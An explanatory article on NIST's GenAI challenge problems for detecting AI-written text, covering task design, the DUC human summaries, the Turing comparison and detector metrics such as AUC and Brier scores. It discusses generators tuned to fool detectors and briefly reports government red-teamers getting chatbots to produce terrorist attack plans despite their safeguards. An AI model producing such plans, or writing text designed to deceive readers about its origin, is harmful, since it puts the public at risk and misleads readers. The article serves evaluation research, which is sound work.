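# Evaluating generative AI with standardised challenge problems

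## What a challenge problem is

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound, video or program code. Many organisations build such systems, and most publish results from tests whose data and conditions they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. A challenge problem is one way to make them easier to compare. An organiser sets every entrant the same task, withholds the answers and scores all entries by the same rule. Researchers also call this a shared task or common-task evaluation, and the method is decades older than today's chatbots.

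The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, has applied challenge problems to generative AI since April 2024 in a programme called GenAI. Two kinds of system take part. A generator produces content, such as a summary or an image. A detector, which NIST's documents call a discriminator, scores how likely an item is to be AI-made.

### The parts, in a worked example

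NIST GenAI began with a pilot on written summaries. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot in enough detail to show how a challenge problem is structured.

A challenge problem starts with a task statement. In NIST's challenge, each generator team received a topic and about 25 news articles on it. Its system had to write, without human help, a fluent summary of at most 250 words that met the information need described in the topic. The imagined reader was a supervisory analyst who had to make a decision. Detector teams received summaries, some written by people and some by machines, but not the articles. Their systems had to score each summary from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning it was more likely to be AI-generated. A task statement also defines what is excluded. NIST excluded texts that a person had drafted and an AI tool had polished, though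 many people use the tools that way.

Every generator team worked from the same topics, 10 in the first round and 45 in the second, and every detector team scored the same test set. The first test set held 104 summaries: 40 by people, 40 by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 24 by the older GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI.

A detector has to identify who wrote each item, and NIST kept the answers secret. Generators are harder to evaluate because a summary has no single right answer. NIST judged their output mainly by how well the detectors could identify it as AI-generated.

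The scoring rule for detectors was based on AUC, the chance that a random AI-made summary gets a higher detection score than a random human-made one. Before scoring, NIST's software rejected any summary over 250 words and flagged detectors that gave every item the same score.

The organiser also runs a baseline, a standard system used for comparison. Without one, a high score might only mean that the test was easy. NIST used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as baseline generators and two existing detection programs as baseline detectors. However, the articles for 4 of the first 10 topics were too long for GPT-3.5 to process.

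The last part of a challenge problem is a published comparison. The pilot had a public leaderboard that updated automatically after each scored submission, and NIST followed it with a full report in June 2025. NIST kept the teams anonymous on its leaderboards.

Unlike many challenge problems, GenAI uses the generators' entries to test the detectors. The detectors' second test set, which had 530 items, included summaries from the first generator round, and their third contained more than 1,500 AI-made summaries. Both sides could adjust their systems between rounds. Eleven detector teams entered the first round, and six of them stayed through the third.

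Other organisers use much the same parts. The front page of PAN's detection task, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, consists largely of a task sentence, a data set, five measures and three baselines. The organisers made the task harder by telling the language models to change their style. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* took entries from September to November 2026. Teams submitted code that predicts whether an AI system answered a given question correctly, and the organisers ran the code on recorded answers that they had never released.

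### Benchmarks, red teams, prizes and audits

A fixed public benchmark is a set of questions and answers that anyone can download. MMLU, released in 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A developer can run a model on them at any time, choose the wording of the instructions and announce the score. This takes little time or money, but nobody outside has checked the run, and the answers may have been in the model's training data. A challenge problem can become a benchmark later if the organiser releases the test set. In the plan for its second text challenge, NIST (2026) reserved the right not to release the test set.

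Red teaming does without a common task. People try to make a system misbehave by any means they can think of, and follow up whatever works. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that federal investigators had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spite of the chatbots' safeguards. One such success proves that a safeguard can fail. How often it fails is another matter, and a fair comparison of the four would need the same attempts on each. (The investigators came from the Government Accountability Office, which is an audit office, but what they did here was red teaming.)

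Prize contests are the closest thing to challenge problems, and often differ only in offering money. TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*, a news item from a university research institute, describes a December 2024 contest in which entrants tried to remove watermarks, which are signals hidden in images to mark their origin. In one track, entrants had to remove the watermarks without spoiling the images and without knowing how the organisers had inserted them. Entrants worked with common data, and the top places won cash. Such a contest differs from a NIST evaluation in its purpose. The organiser of a contest only needs to rank the top entrants correctly to award the prizes, while a measurement laboratory also wants to know how the other entrants did and which items they failed on.

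An audit examines a single system, usually one already in use, following a procedure set by a law or contract. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who screen job candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor compare how often it favours candidates of each sex and ethnic group, and must publish a summary. The result applies only to that employer's tool, and no competing tool has to be tested.

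### Where the method came from

In the early years of speech recognition, laboratories tested their systems on their own recordings, with their own speakers and vocabularies. A reader could learn almost nothing by comparing a 5% error rate at one laboratory with a 10% rate at another. In the mid-1980s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for much of the American work, began requiring the teams it funded to run their systems on common recordings. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, took charge of the test data and the scoring. It used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct one. As error rates fell, the organisers moved from spoken commands with a vocabulary of about a thousand words to harder speech, including newspaper text and telephone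 conversation.

NIST applied the method to search in 1992 with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The hidden answers were hard to produce because nobody could read hundreds of thousands of documents to find every one relevant to a query. The organisers therefore pooled the top-ranked documents from all the entrants and had assessors judge only those. The entries thus helped to make the answer key, somewhat as GenAI's generators now supply the detectors' test. TREC's organisers credit it with test collections that researchers used for years, and with a rough doubling of search effectiveness in its first six years. The evidence for the doubling relies on one system, Cornell University's SMART, whose developers ran successive versions of it on the same collections. These results are good evidence of progress but weaker evidence that TREC caused it, because computers and methods were improving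 anyway.

From 2001 to 2007 NIST also ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) on automatic summarisation, for which human assessors wrote reference summaries to compare with the machine-generated ones. DUC gave researchers a shared collection of articles and summaries. Iyer and colleagues report that the news articles in GenAI's text pilot came from DUC.

### Prompts, training data and fine-tuning

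Most text generators are built around a language model, a program that continues a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which its developers set by training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, called the training data, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. If the training data includes the items of a test, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

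Fine-tuning is a second, shorter course of training on a narrower set of examples, such as articles paired with good summaries, or texts labelled "human" or "AI". One of NIST's baseline detectors, RADAR-Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned version of Vicuna, an openly available language model. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it affects how the model handles every later request.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to work from, such as instructions, a question or source material. It does not change the model's weights. NIST's *GenAI* page for its code pilot, a challenge in which systems write tests for small programs, gives a complete example. The prompt starts with a description of a function that adds two whole numbers and must report an error if it receives anything else. It then has a request for a thorough set of tests of that function, some advice (test the unusual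 cases, write only tests that you are confident are correct) and exact rules for the layout. Because wording can change the output a good deal, teams in the code pilot had to use one prompt that NIST had fixed for everybody and one to nine of their own.

The same prompt can also yield a different text each time, because a model usually picks its next token partly at random. For its second text challenge, NIST told teams to fix the settings that control this randomness, so that identical inputs produce identical outputs.

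### NIST GenAI

NIST announced GenAI on 29 April 2024, alongside four draft guidance documents. *Department of Commerce announces new actions related to Executive Order on AI* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Orrick, covers the release of those drafts. The programme was part of NIST's response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the agency expected it to inform the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST. NIST promised "a series of challenge problems" on the capabilities and limits of generative AI, and meant to use them to "identify strategies to promote information integrity", meaning the trustworthiness of information in circulation. It also had the narrower goal of helping people tell whether a text, picture or recording came from a person or a machine. A detection contest addresses this narrower goal more directly than it addresses information integrity.

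The pilot had only generators and detectors. In September 2025 NIST (2025) added a third role, the prompter, a team that writes the instructions for a generator but does not build one. Prompter teams write two sets of prompts, one to elicit accurate text from the generator and one to elicit text that is misleading yet believable. NIST wants the misleading texts because they can be used to train detectors to recognise similar ones, according to its *GenAI* page for the 2026 text challenge. Detectors in this challenge must also estimate what share of the general public would believe a text's main message. Pilot teams submitted their systems' output, but generator and detector teams now have to submit the systems themselves, as sealed software packages that NIST runs on its own servers.

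Anyone who accepts the participation rules may enter. Teams may use NIST's data only for the challenge and only for non-commercial research. They may not pass the data on, and must stop using it when the challenge ends. They may train their systems on other public data but not on data that NIST has released, and nobody may look through the test items by hand. Each team must make at least one valid submission to every challenge it registers for and send someone to the workshop afterwards to explain its approach. Iyer and colleagues add that entrants from outside the United States may face extra vetting.

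NIST may publish participants' names with their rankings. A participant may write about its own results in a paper, but it may not use its ranking in an advertisement or suggest that NIST endorses its product. Without this rule, companies that sell AI detectors to schools and publishers might advertise first place in a government test.

Image and code pilots followed the text pilot. *NIST GenAI Challenge Announcement* (Majurski, 2025) introduced the image pilot, which tested which generators could deceive both the best detectors and human viewers. NIST again limited the task to wholly AI-made items and excluded pictures that a person had only resized or sharpened with AI tools.

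| Date | Challenge | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Text pilot | NIST launches the pilot |
| 27 January 2025 | Text pilot | The third and last detector round ends |
| March 2025 | Image pilot | NIST launches generator and detector tracks |
| June 2025 | Text pilot | NIST publishes the results |
| 23 July to 12 September 2025 | Code pilot | First round |
| September 2025 | Second text challenge | NIST posts the first plan, with prompters |
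| 5 December 2025 to 6 March 2026 | Code pilot | Second round |
| 9 March 2026 | Second text challenge | Registration opens |
| October 2026 | Second text challenge; image watermark challenge | Launch month for both on NIST's site |

NIST now lists GenAI alongside ARIA, a programme on the science of measuring AI, and AITE, which tests models on data that NIST keeps sequestered. Kelley (2026) reported AITE's launch in July 2026 in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. NIST's site now uses "super intelligence" where older documents use "AI", but the systems under test are the same. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to make this change but left the existing legal definitions alone for the time being.

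The February 2026 plan for the second text challenge scheduled a dry run (a rehearsal on sample data) to open on 25 May, followed by two scored phases between 27 July and 30 October. NIST later postponed the dry run to September and October and replaced the dates of both scored phases with "TBD".

The latest known status dates from October 2026, when NIST listed the text and watermark challenges as "ongoing". That label overstated their progress, because the text dry-run submissions and the watermark evaluation plan were both still due "soon". Until the plan is published, teams cannot know what a watermark entry has to do. NIST also listed a new image challenge and a first audio challenge as "upcoming".

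## What it means for AI text to be indistinguishable from human text

AI text is indistinguishable from human text when no detector can tell the two apart better than by guessing. Nobody can try every possible detector, so a contest can only show that the detectors entered in it failed. Lee and Iyer pointed out at a workshop on NIST's text pilot that the result also depends on which human texts the organiser uses for comparison (*NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, 2025). A claim of indistinguishability is therefore incomplete without details of the detectors and human texts used.

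### Indistinguishability and deception

Iyer and colleagues name two goals that a generator team in the pilot could pursue. One is indistinguishability, where detectors give AI-made and human-made summaries the same distribution of scores. An AI-made summary then scores higher than a human-made one about half the time, which is an AUC of 0.5. The other is deception, where detectors rate the AI-made summaries as more human than the human-made ones, and the AUC falls below 0.5.

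Strictly speaking, deceptive text is easy to distinguish from human text. If a detector rates nearly every AI summary as more human than nearly every human one, reversing its scores produces an excellent detector. In the third round of the pilot, one detector had an AUC of 0.0083 against one generator, so its reversed scores would have ranked an AI summary and a human one correctly more than 99% of the time. Until someone checks the detector against texts of known origin and discovers the reversal, users will still be fooled, because they will take a low score to mean that a human wrote the text.

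NIST has changed its mind about how to treat deception. In its original plan for generator teams, NIST (2024) defined success as an AUC close to 0.5, meaning that detectors could not tell AI text from human text. The 2025 results report also accepted extreme misclassification, where detectors rate AI text as more human than human text. In the plan for the second text challenge, NIST again prefers indistinguishability and calls extreme misclassification "an artifact of over-deception". Iyer and colleagues want indistinguishability to help people judge how far to trust AI with writing that people used to do. They consider extreme misclassification important for national security, since an adversary would want its text to pass as human. NIST's current preference suits a test of how closely a machine can write like a person, but it suits a test of adversaries less well, because someone posting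 fake reviews would be happy to have them rated more human than real ones.

An AUC of 0.5 is also weaker evidence of indistinguishability than identical score distributions for human and AI texts. If a detector gave every human text 0.5, half the AI texts 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the AUC would be 0.5, but anyone could separate the two groups perfectly from their scores.

### Quality and truth

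AI text that reads well to people can still be easy for software to detect. The operator of a language model can restrict its random choice of tokens to the most likely ones, which makes the text more fluent by removing odd words. But people sometimes use unlikely words, so software can detect that the restricted text is too regular. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) describes this as a trade-off that developers overlook when they tune a system to fool human readers. The models of 2019 were far weaker than today's, but the same problem could affect any model restricted in this way.

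DUC, NIST's older series of summarisation contests, graded the quality of texts without having assessors judge who had written them. *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* (Dang, 2007) lists six marks, each from 1 to 5, for grammar, repetition, clear reference, focus, structure and content. One machine-made summary, on the treaty banning land mines, got 5 for grammar and 4 for content. Few readers would take it for a person's work, because it strings together sentences from different news reports, so that France and Germany ratify the treaty "on Thursday", Kenya will do so "next year" and South Africa is about to sign it "this week".

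The software for the GenAI pilot also compared each summary with its source articles to measure quality, but Iyer and colleagues use only detection scores in their published analysis.

NIST left factual accuracy out of the pilot. Lee and Iyer put it in a later stage of the programme. In the first stage, NIST assesses whether a text is human or AI-made, and in the second, whether readers would believe it. NIST might assess whether the text is factual only after those two stages.

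### The pilot's rounds

Generator teams received a set of articles, a title and a short request for each topic. NIST's sample request was "Describe the activities of John Smith and the North Medical Center." Each team's system then wrote summaries for the analyst. It had to handle each topic separately, and a submission had to cover all of them. Teams also had to state whether they had trained the system for this task or used an existing one. NIST's software cleaned up the summaries' spacing and character encoding and screened them for offensive language before the detector teams received them.

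A detector received much less information than the generator. NIST's plan for detector teams (2024) describes a folder of plain text files with an index of file numbers, so a detector had neither the request nor the articles given to the generator. It had to score each file independently.

Each of the two generator rounds supplied new summaries for the next detector round, and each new test set included everything from the previous one.

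| Detector round | Topics | Human summaries | AI summaries from NIST's baselines | AI summaries from generator teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 | 64 | 0 |
| Second | 25 | 100 | 160 | 270 |
| Third | 45 | 180 | 288 | 1,215 |

Between rounds, generator teams could see on the leaderboard how well a NIST baseline detector had done against their summaries, but they had to wait for the next detector round to learn how the competing detectors had done. Iyer and colleagues compare the arrangement to adversarial training, in which two programs improve by competing with each other over many cycles. The pilot had only two cycles, and the detectors went last, so the generator teams had no chance to respond. Better detection in the final round is therefore weak evidence that detectors would stay ahead if the contest continued.

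Some teams entered both a generator and a detector. Iyer and colleagues excluded every pairing of a team's detector with its own generator from their comparisons. This is sensible because a team could easily train a detector to recognise patterns in its own generator's text.

### Whose writing counts as human

The human side of the comparison did not adapt, and the first 40 human summaries appeared in all three test sets. Who wrote them matters a good deal because they define "human" for the whole pilot.

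The evidence strongly suggests that the pilot's articles came from DUC 2007, though Iyer and colleagues do not give the year. According to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, that year's main task had 45 topics with 25 articles each, and four people wrote a summary of about 250 words for every topic. The GenAI pilot had the same numbers, and its instructions to generators repeat the 2007 wording almost exactly. The sample file in the plan for detector teams also has the topic number D0701, which matches the form of the 2007 topic numbers in Dang's slides. The 2005 contest does not fit, because NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes 50 topics, with 25 to 50 articles each from the *Financial Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

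The writers in 2007 were ten NIST assessors, whom Dang identifies only by the letters A to J. They wrote 180 summaries, an average of 18 each. NIST's *DUC 2007 Guidelines* set 28 February 2007 as the date for returning the evaluated results, so the assessors must have finished by about then. The articles they summarised came from the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and China's Xinhua agency between 1996 and 2000.

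The human summaries from 2007 have the advantage of predating ChatGPT, whereas an organiser who commissions summaries today has to trust the writers not to use it or watch them work. People and machines in the pilot also summarised the same articles, so the subject matter does not reveal which of them wrote a summary.

Other cues remain, and a detector could use them without learning anything general about human writing:

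- Ten colleagues doing the same job may share habits of phrasing. For a companion task in 2007, NIST gave all its assessors the same scenario and instructions, as NIST's *DUC 2007 Update Summary Task* shows.
- The assessors' summaries were DUC's answer key, a purpose that rewards packing in facts. Puduppully, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Document Summarization with Centroid-Based Pretraining*, print a human summary from the 2007 set that lists dates and sums of money in clipped phrases. A chatbot asked for a "fluent" summary would probably write smoother prose.
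- Human and AI summaries may differ in length. The assessors aimed at about 250 words, while a machine could stop well short of the limit. For *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a large comparison of detectors, the researchers matched human and AI texts by length to remove this cue. NIST set only an upper limit.
- The sample contains no weak writers. In Dang's figures, each assessor averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 for content, while the best machine averaged 3.4. (The marks may flatter the assessors a little, since the person marking each topic had also written one of its summaries.)

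Iyer and colleagues warn that some detectors may be biased towards the linguistic patterns of these human summaries. The bias can also help a generator. A team that taught its system to write like ten NIST assessors could do well in the pilot and still produce text that stands out among student essays or product reviews.

New summaries of the same articles by people outside NIST would show how much this matters. If a detector flagged many of them as AI-made, it would probably have learned to recognise the assessors' writing rather than human writing in general. NIST made a similar plan in 2005, to collect up to ten human summaries for some topics and study how much people differ at this task.

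### Four hard cases

Indistinguishability from human text is evidence of writing ability only when the text is new. A generator that had stored the human-written DUC summaries could return one for each topic. Any consistent detector would give the copy and the original the same score, so the generator would be indistinguishable from a human writer without having summarised anything. Detectors could not search the test set for duplicates because they had to score each file independently. NIST barred generator teams from using its public data, and according to NIST's *DUC 2007 Past Data*, anyone who wants the old articles must sign a user agreement. These rules don't prevent a team from using a language model whose developer may have included the summaries in its training data years earlier, and papers such as the one by Puduppully and colleagues have published at least some of them.

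A short, vague summary could pass as human writing, and so fully meet the pilot's goal, yet be useless to the analyst. NIST's software rejected empty summaries but set no minimum standard of usefulness. Detectors could not enforce one because they had no access to the analyst's request. A team might even gain by writing less, since *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* reports that detectors became more accurate as excerpts got longer.

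A summary can be fluent but false, for example if the system invents a court ruling or gets a death toll wrong. A detector with no access to the articles would catch the error only if it made the text look odd. A summary with a plausible error would therefore keep its good score, though it could do the analyst more harm than a clumsy but accurate one. The believability estimates in the second text challenge do not measure whether a text is true.

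**A text drafted by AI and edited by a person** has no clear correct label, since neither "human" nor "AI" is quite right. In the other three cases, the author is clear but the score is misleading. Most people would still call the text AI-made if an editor corrected two commas, but many would call it the editor's if she rewrote every sentence and kept only the order of the argument. NIST avoided the problem by excluding mixed texts, and Iyer and colleagues list the strict division between human and AI text as a limitation of the study.

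Other researchers have tried finer labels. *FAID* (2025), a paper on fine-grained detection, cites work on finding the boundary between the human and machine parts of an essay, and on labelling single sentences. These approaches suit a text in which a person wrote some passages and a machine wrote the rest, but not one in which both worked on the same sentence, as happens when one polishes the other's draft.

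Even the pilot's "AI" texts had some human input, because a person chose the instructions given to the language model. NIST's 2024 plan for generator teams describes the scores as measuring people and language models "together as a system".

### Comparison with Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his imitation game, a human judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which.

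Turing's judge can ask questions, press the point if an answer seems evasive, or change the subject to something that machines handle badly. A pilot detector received one finished text and could not ask questions, so a generator could pass without being able to answer any about its own summary. Turing's judge also compares two players directly, and the human player can try to help the judge. The ten assessors had finished their work 17 years before the pilot, so they could not help the detectors.

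In another respect the pilot was harder for the machine, because software can detect small statistical regularities across hundreds of words that a person reading at normal speed would miss. In the 2019 study of automatic detection, expert human raters had a median accuracy of 74%, below that of the best detector.

The pilot's results do not show whether people would have been fooled. Iyer and colleagues include "skillful human" judges among those a generator might try to defeat, but only software scored the summaries, and the rules barred the detector teams from reading them. Accuracy at spotting AI text varied widely among the raters in the 2019 study, and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that regular users of the chatbot are good at it. Turing had in mind an average judge with five minutes for questions. An organiser using human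 judges today would have to decide how much experience with chatbots they should have, because the same generator might pass with one group and fail with another.

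## How detectors are scored

Each detector in the NIST pilot gave every summary a score between 0 and 1. Organisers have to reduce hundreds of these scores to a few figures to rank the detectors, and anyone using a detector on real texts has to turn each score into a decision. The measures used can disagree so sharply that the same detector looks nearly perfect by one and useless by another.

A reader can work out most of them by hand for a detector that has scored eight texts:

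| Source | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| AI | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Human | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

### True and false positive rates

To get decisions from scores, the user picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. The AI-made texts then divide into true positives (TP), which the detector flags, and false negatives (FN), which it misses. The human-made texts divide into false positives (FP), which it wrongly flags, and true negatives (TN), which it leaves alone. These counts give two rates:

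- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example flags three of the four AI texts and one of the four human texts, so its TPR is 75% and its FPR is 25%. A threshold of 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses half the AI texts. A threshold of 0.25 catches all the AI texts but wrongly flags two human ones. The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged text. A university that punishes students whose work is flagged needs a very low FPR, while a moderator who only wants a shortlist of posts to review can accept more false alarms.

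Both rates are measured on texts of known origin. They do not give the chance that a flagged text is AI-made, because that also depends on how common AI text is where the detector is used.

### The ROC curve, AUC and equal error rate

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. In the example, the two highest scores belong to AI texts, so the curve rises to a TPR of 50% before the first false positive. It reaches a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%, and 100% at an FPR of 50%. On average, a detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

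AUC is the area under this curve. For the example it is (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 1), or 0.8125. Counting pairs of one AI text and one human text gives the same answer. The AI texts at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all four human texts, the one at 0.6 outscores three and the one at 0.3 outscores two, so the AI text scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which is also 0.8125.

AUC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so NIST's leaderboard also showed each detector's TPR at an FPR of 10% and a partial AUC for the low-FPR range. In the first test set, which had 40 human summaries, an FPR of 10% allowed four false alarms. That rate is lenient for some purposes, since a teacher with 30 honest students would wrongly accuse three of them.

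The leaderboard also listed the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of human texts wrongly flagged (the FPR) equals the share of AI texts missed. In the example, it is 25%, at a threshold of 0.5. NIST's software also drew a detection error tradeoff curve, which plots the share of AI texts missed against the FPR and includes the equal error rate as the point where the two are equal. The equal error rate is a fair summary if both mistakes are equally harmful, which is seldom true when a flag leads to an accusation.

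### The Brier score and calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score also depends on their size, because it measures how far each one is from the right answer, which is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one. If p is the detection score, the formulas are:

- BrierT = the average of (1 − p)² over the AI-made texts
- BrierN = the average of p² over the human-made texts
- Brier score = λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN

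Here λ is the assumed share of AI texts, which Iyer and colleagues set to one half, as is customary. Lower Brier scores are better. Because errors are squared, an error of 0.7 counts 49 times as much as an error of 0.1. In the example, BrierT is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49) / 4, or 0.175, and BrierN is also 0.175. Lee and Iyer suggest taking the square root to make the result easier to interpret. In the example the square root is 0.42, which is roughly the typical distance between a detector's score and the truth.

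The choice of λ matters when a test set is unbalanced. The pilot's third test set had 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human ones. According to Lee and Iyer, one entry in the pilot gave every summary a score of 1. A plain average over all the summaries in the third test set would give such an entry a Brier score of 0.11, which looks excellent. With λ at one half, it would get 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

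Dividing all eight scores in the example by ten keeps their order the same, so AUC is still 13/16. But BrierT rises from 0.175 to about 0.87, because the AI texts now score between 0.03 and 0.09, and BrierN falls to about 0.002. The detector ranks texts as well as before, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would never flag one.

A detector can rank texts well and still be poorly calibrated. A calibrated detector's scores work as probabilities, so about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are AI-made. Two entries in the pilot's first round ranked GPT-4's summaries and the human ones well but were poorly calibrated. One, with an AUC of 0.968, scored human summaries too high; its BrierN of 0.234 means that it typically gave them nearly 0.5. The other, with an AUC of 0.987, scored AI summaries too low; its BrierT of 0.158 means that it typically gave them only about 0.6. An organiser could correct either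 one by rescaling its scores against texts of known origin, but rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot correct a bad ranking.

Calibration alone is not enough either. If half the texts are AI-made, a detector that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user tell AI texts from human ones. To get a low Brier score, a detector must both separate the two kinds of text and give calibrated probabilities. Iyer and colleagues use "calibration" more loosely, to mean scores close to 1 for AI texts and close to 0 for human ones.

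Few users can tell whether a detector's percentage is calibrated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated". The figure could be the probability that an AI wrote the essay, which is how most people would read it, but it could equally be the share of sentences that look machine-written, a percentile in some reference collection, or a raw score that the software has rescaled to look like a probability.

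Other organisers' figures also need care. PAN reports the complement of the Brier score, so higher is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.75 instead of 0.25. PAN also uses C@1, which treats a score of exactly 0.5 as a refusal to answer and gives it the average accuracy of the other cases. Under C@1, a detector can therefore decline hard cases without being marked wrong on them, whereas each 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.25 to the Brier calculation.

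### Where the numbers mislead

In the pilot case with an AUC of 0.0083, the detector ranked the summaries almost perfectly but in reverse. BrierT was 0.9999, so the detector gave the AI summaries scores of practically zero. The human summaries scored higher, but AUC does not measure by how much. A user would have seen "human" for every text if the human summaries scored 0.001, but nearly every label reversed if they scored 0.9.

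The same generator entry had an AUC of 0.4972, close to chance, against another detector from the same team. That detector's BrierT was 1.0000, which means it rated every AI summary as certainly written by a person. Its published results fit a detector that scored one of the 180 human summaries at 1 and all the others at 0. Nearly every comparison between a human summary and an AI one would then be a tie, and ties count half, which would put the AUC just under 0.5. Against seven entries from a different generator team, the same detector flagged every AI summary and had an AUC of 0.9972. An AUC near 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether a detector is unsure or is confidently missing every summary from a particular generator.

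A detector can have an AUC of 0.5 even when its scores separate AI texts from human ones perfectly. In the earlier example, half the AI texts scored well above all the human ones and half scored well below. The ROC curve shows that a threshold just above the human scores catches half the AI texts with no false alarms.

Two very different detectors can both get a Brier score of 0.25. One always answers 0.5, so its squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 on every text. The other answers only 0 or 1 and is right 75% of the time, so its squared error is 1 on a quarter of the texts and 0 on the rest. AUC distinguishes them, because it is 0.5 for the first detector and 0.75 for the second if the second's error rate is the same on human and AI texts.

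Combining measures helps only if together they cover errors on both AI and human texts. Lee and Iyer counted a detector as beating a generator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT below 0.25. This rule leaves out BrierN, which measures error on human texts. A detector that scored every AI text at 0.91 and every human text at 0.90 would meet the rule with an AUC of 1 and a BrierT of 0.008, despite rating every human text as probably machine-written. Iyer and colleagues also define BrierMax, the larger of BrierT and BrierN, which would reveal this failure by giving the detector a score of 0.81.

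### What counts as success for a generator

These ambiguities matter most for generators, because NIST judges them by how badly the detectors do. In its answers to questions about the pilot, NIST told generator teams to expect to work on lowering the detectors' AUC, and it named no lower limit. By that standard 0.0083 is almost the best result possible. NIST's later return to a target close to 0.5 has not reached all its documents:

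| NIST document | Target for AUC | Target for the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot results, June 2025 | 0.5 or below | BrierT of 0.25 or above |
| First plan for the second text challenge, September 2025 | 0.5 or below | 0.25 or above |
| Revised plan, February 2026 | Close to 0.5 | Close to 0.25 |
| Challenge web page, June 2026 | 0.5 or below | 0.25 or above |

The change began before February. In its first plan, NIST already valued indistinguishability more than fooling detectors and asked prompter teams for an AUC close to 0.5, but it still counted any generator with an AUC at or below 0.5 as a success. NIST dropped that allowance in the revised plan, on the grounds that extreme misclassification does not reflect "genuine alignment with human-written quality".

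NIST's web page for the challenge still lists an AUC of 0.5 or below as success, so a generator with an AUC of 0.1 would meet that criterion but fail under the plan. NIST had said that it would adjust the plan after discussions with the registered teams, and it would do well to resolve the discrepancy at the same time.

The revised plan also gives the same Brier score two meanings. It says that a score close to 0.25 shows the detector is "consistently confused" when describing the target for prompters, but "confidently misled" when describing the target for generators. The second description comes from the earlier version, which asked for a score of 0.25 or above and said that the detector would then be "guessing or confidently misled". Guessing corresponded to 0.25 and confident error to higher scores. NIST changed the target to "closer to 0.25" but kept "confidently misled", which no longer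 applied. Elsewhere, the revised plan correctly says that a score of 0.25 indicates total uncertainty and a higher score indicates that the detector is confidently wrong.

A target AUC of 0.5 creates a problem that a target below 0.5 did not. NIST plans to average a prompter team's AUC over all its prompts for a given generator. If detectors identified the output of half the prompts perfectly (an AUC of 1) and got the other half exactly backwards (an AUC of 0), the average would be 0.5, and the team would appear to have produced perfectly human-like text. Averaging each prompt's distance from 0.5 would avoid this. NIST has also not set how close to 0.5 an AUC must be, and with small sets of texts it can differ noticeably from 0.5 by chance.

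### The theoretical ceiling

A contest can only test the detectors that people enter. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can do. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text.

Every possible text has some probability of coming from the human source and some probability of coming from the AI. To find TV, take the difference between the two probabilities for each text, ignore the minus signs, add up the differences and halve the total. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common. Suppose there were only three possible texts:

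| Text | Probability from a human | Probability from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so TV is 0.2. This is also the largest gap any detector can achieve between its true and false positive rates. For instance, a detector that flags only text C has a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 20%.

The limit on AUC follows from this gap. At every threshold, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most TV, so the ROC curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal. That puts a triangle in the top left corner of the plot out of reach. Its two shorter sides each have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the whole square gives the ceiling:

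AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, but the best detector may not reach it. With the three texts above, the best detector scores C highest and A lowest, for an AUC of 0.63. A detector could reach 0.68 only if 20% of the AI's texts were ones no human would write, the AI never produced the most typical 20% of human texts, and it matched human writing exactly in everything else.

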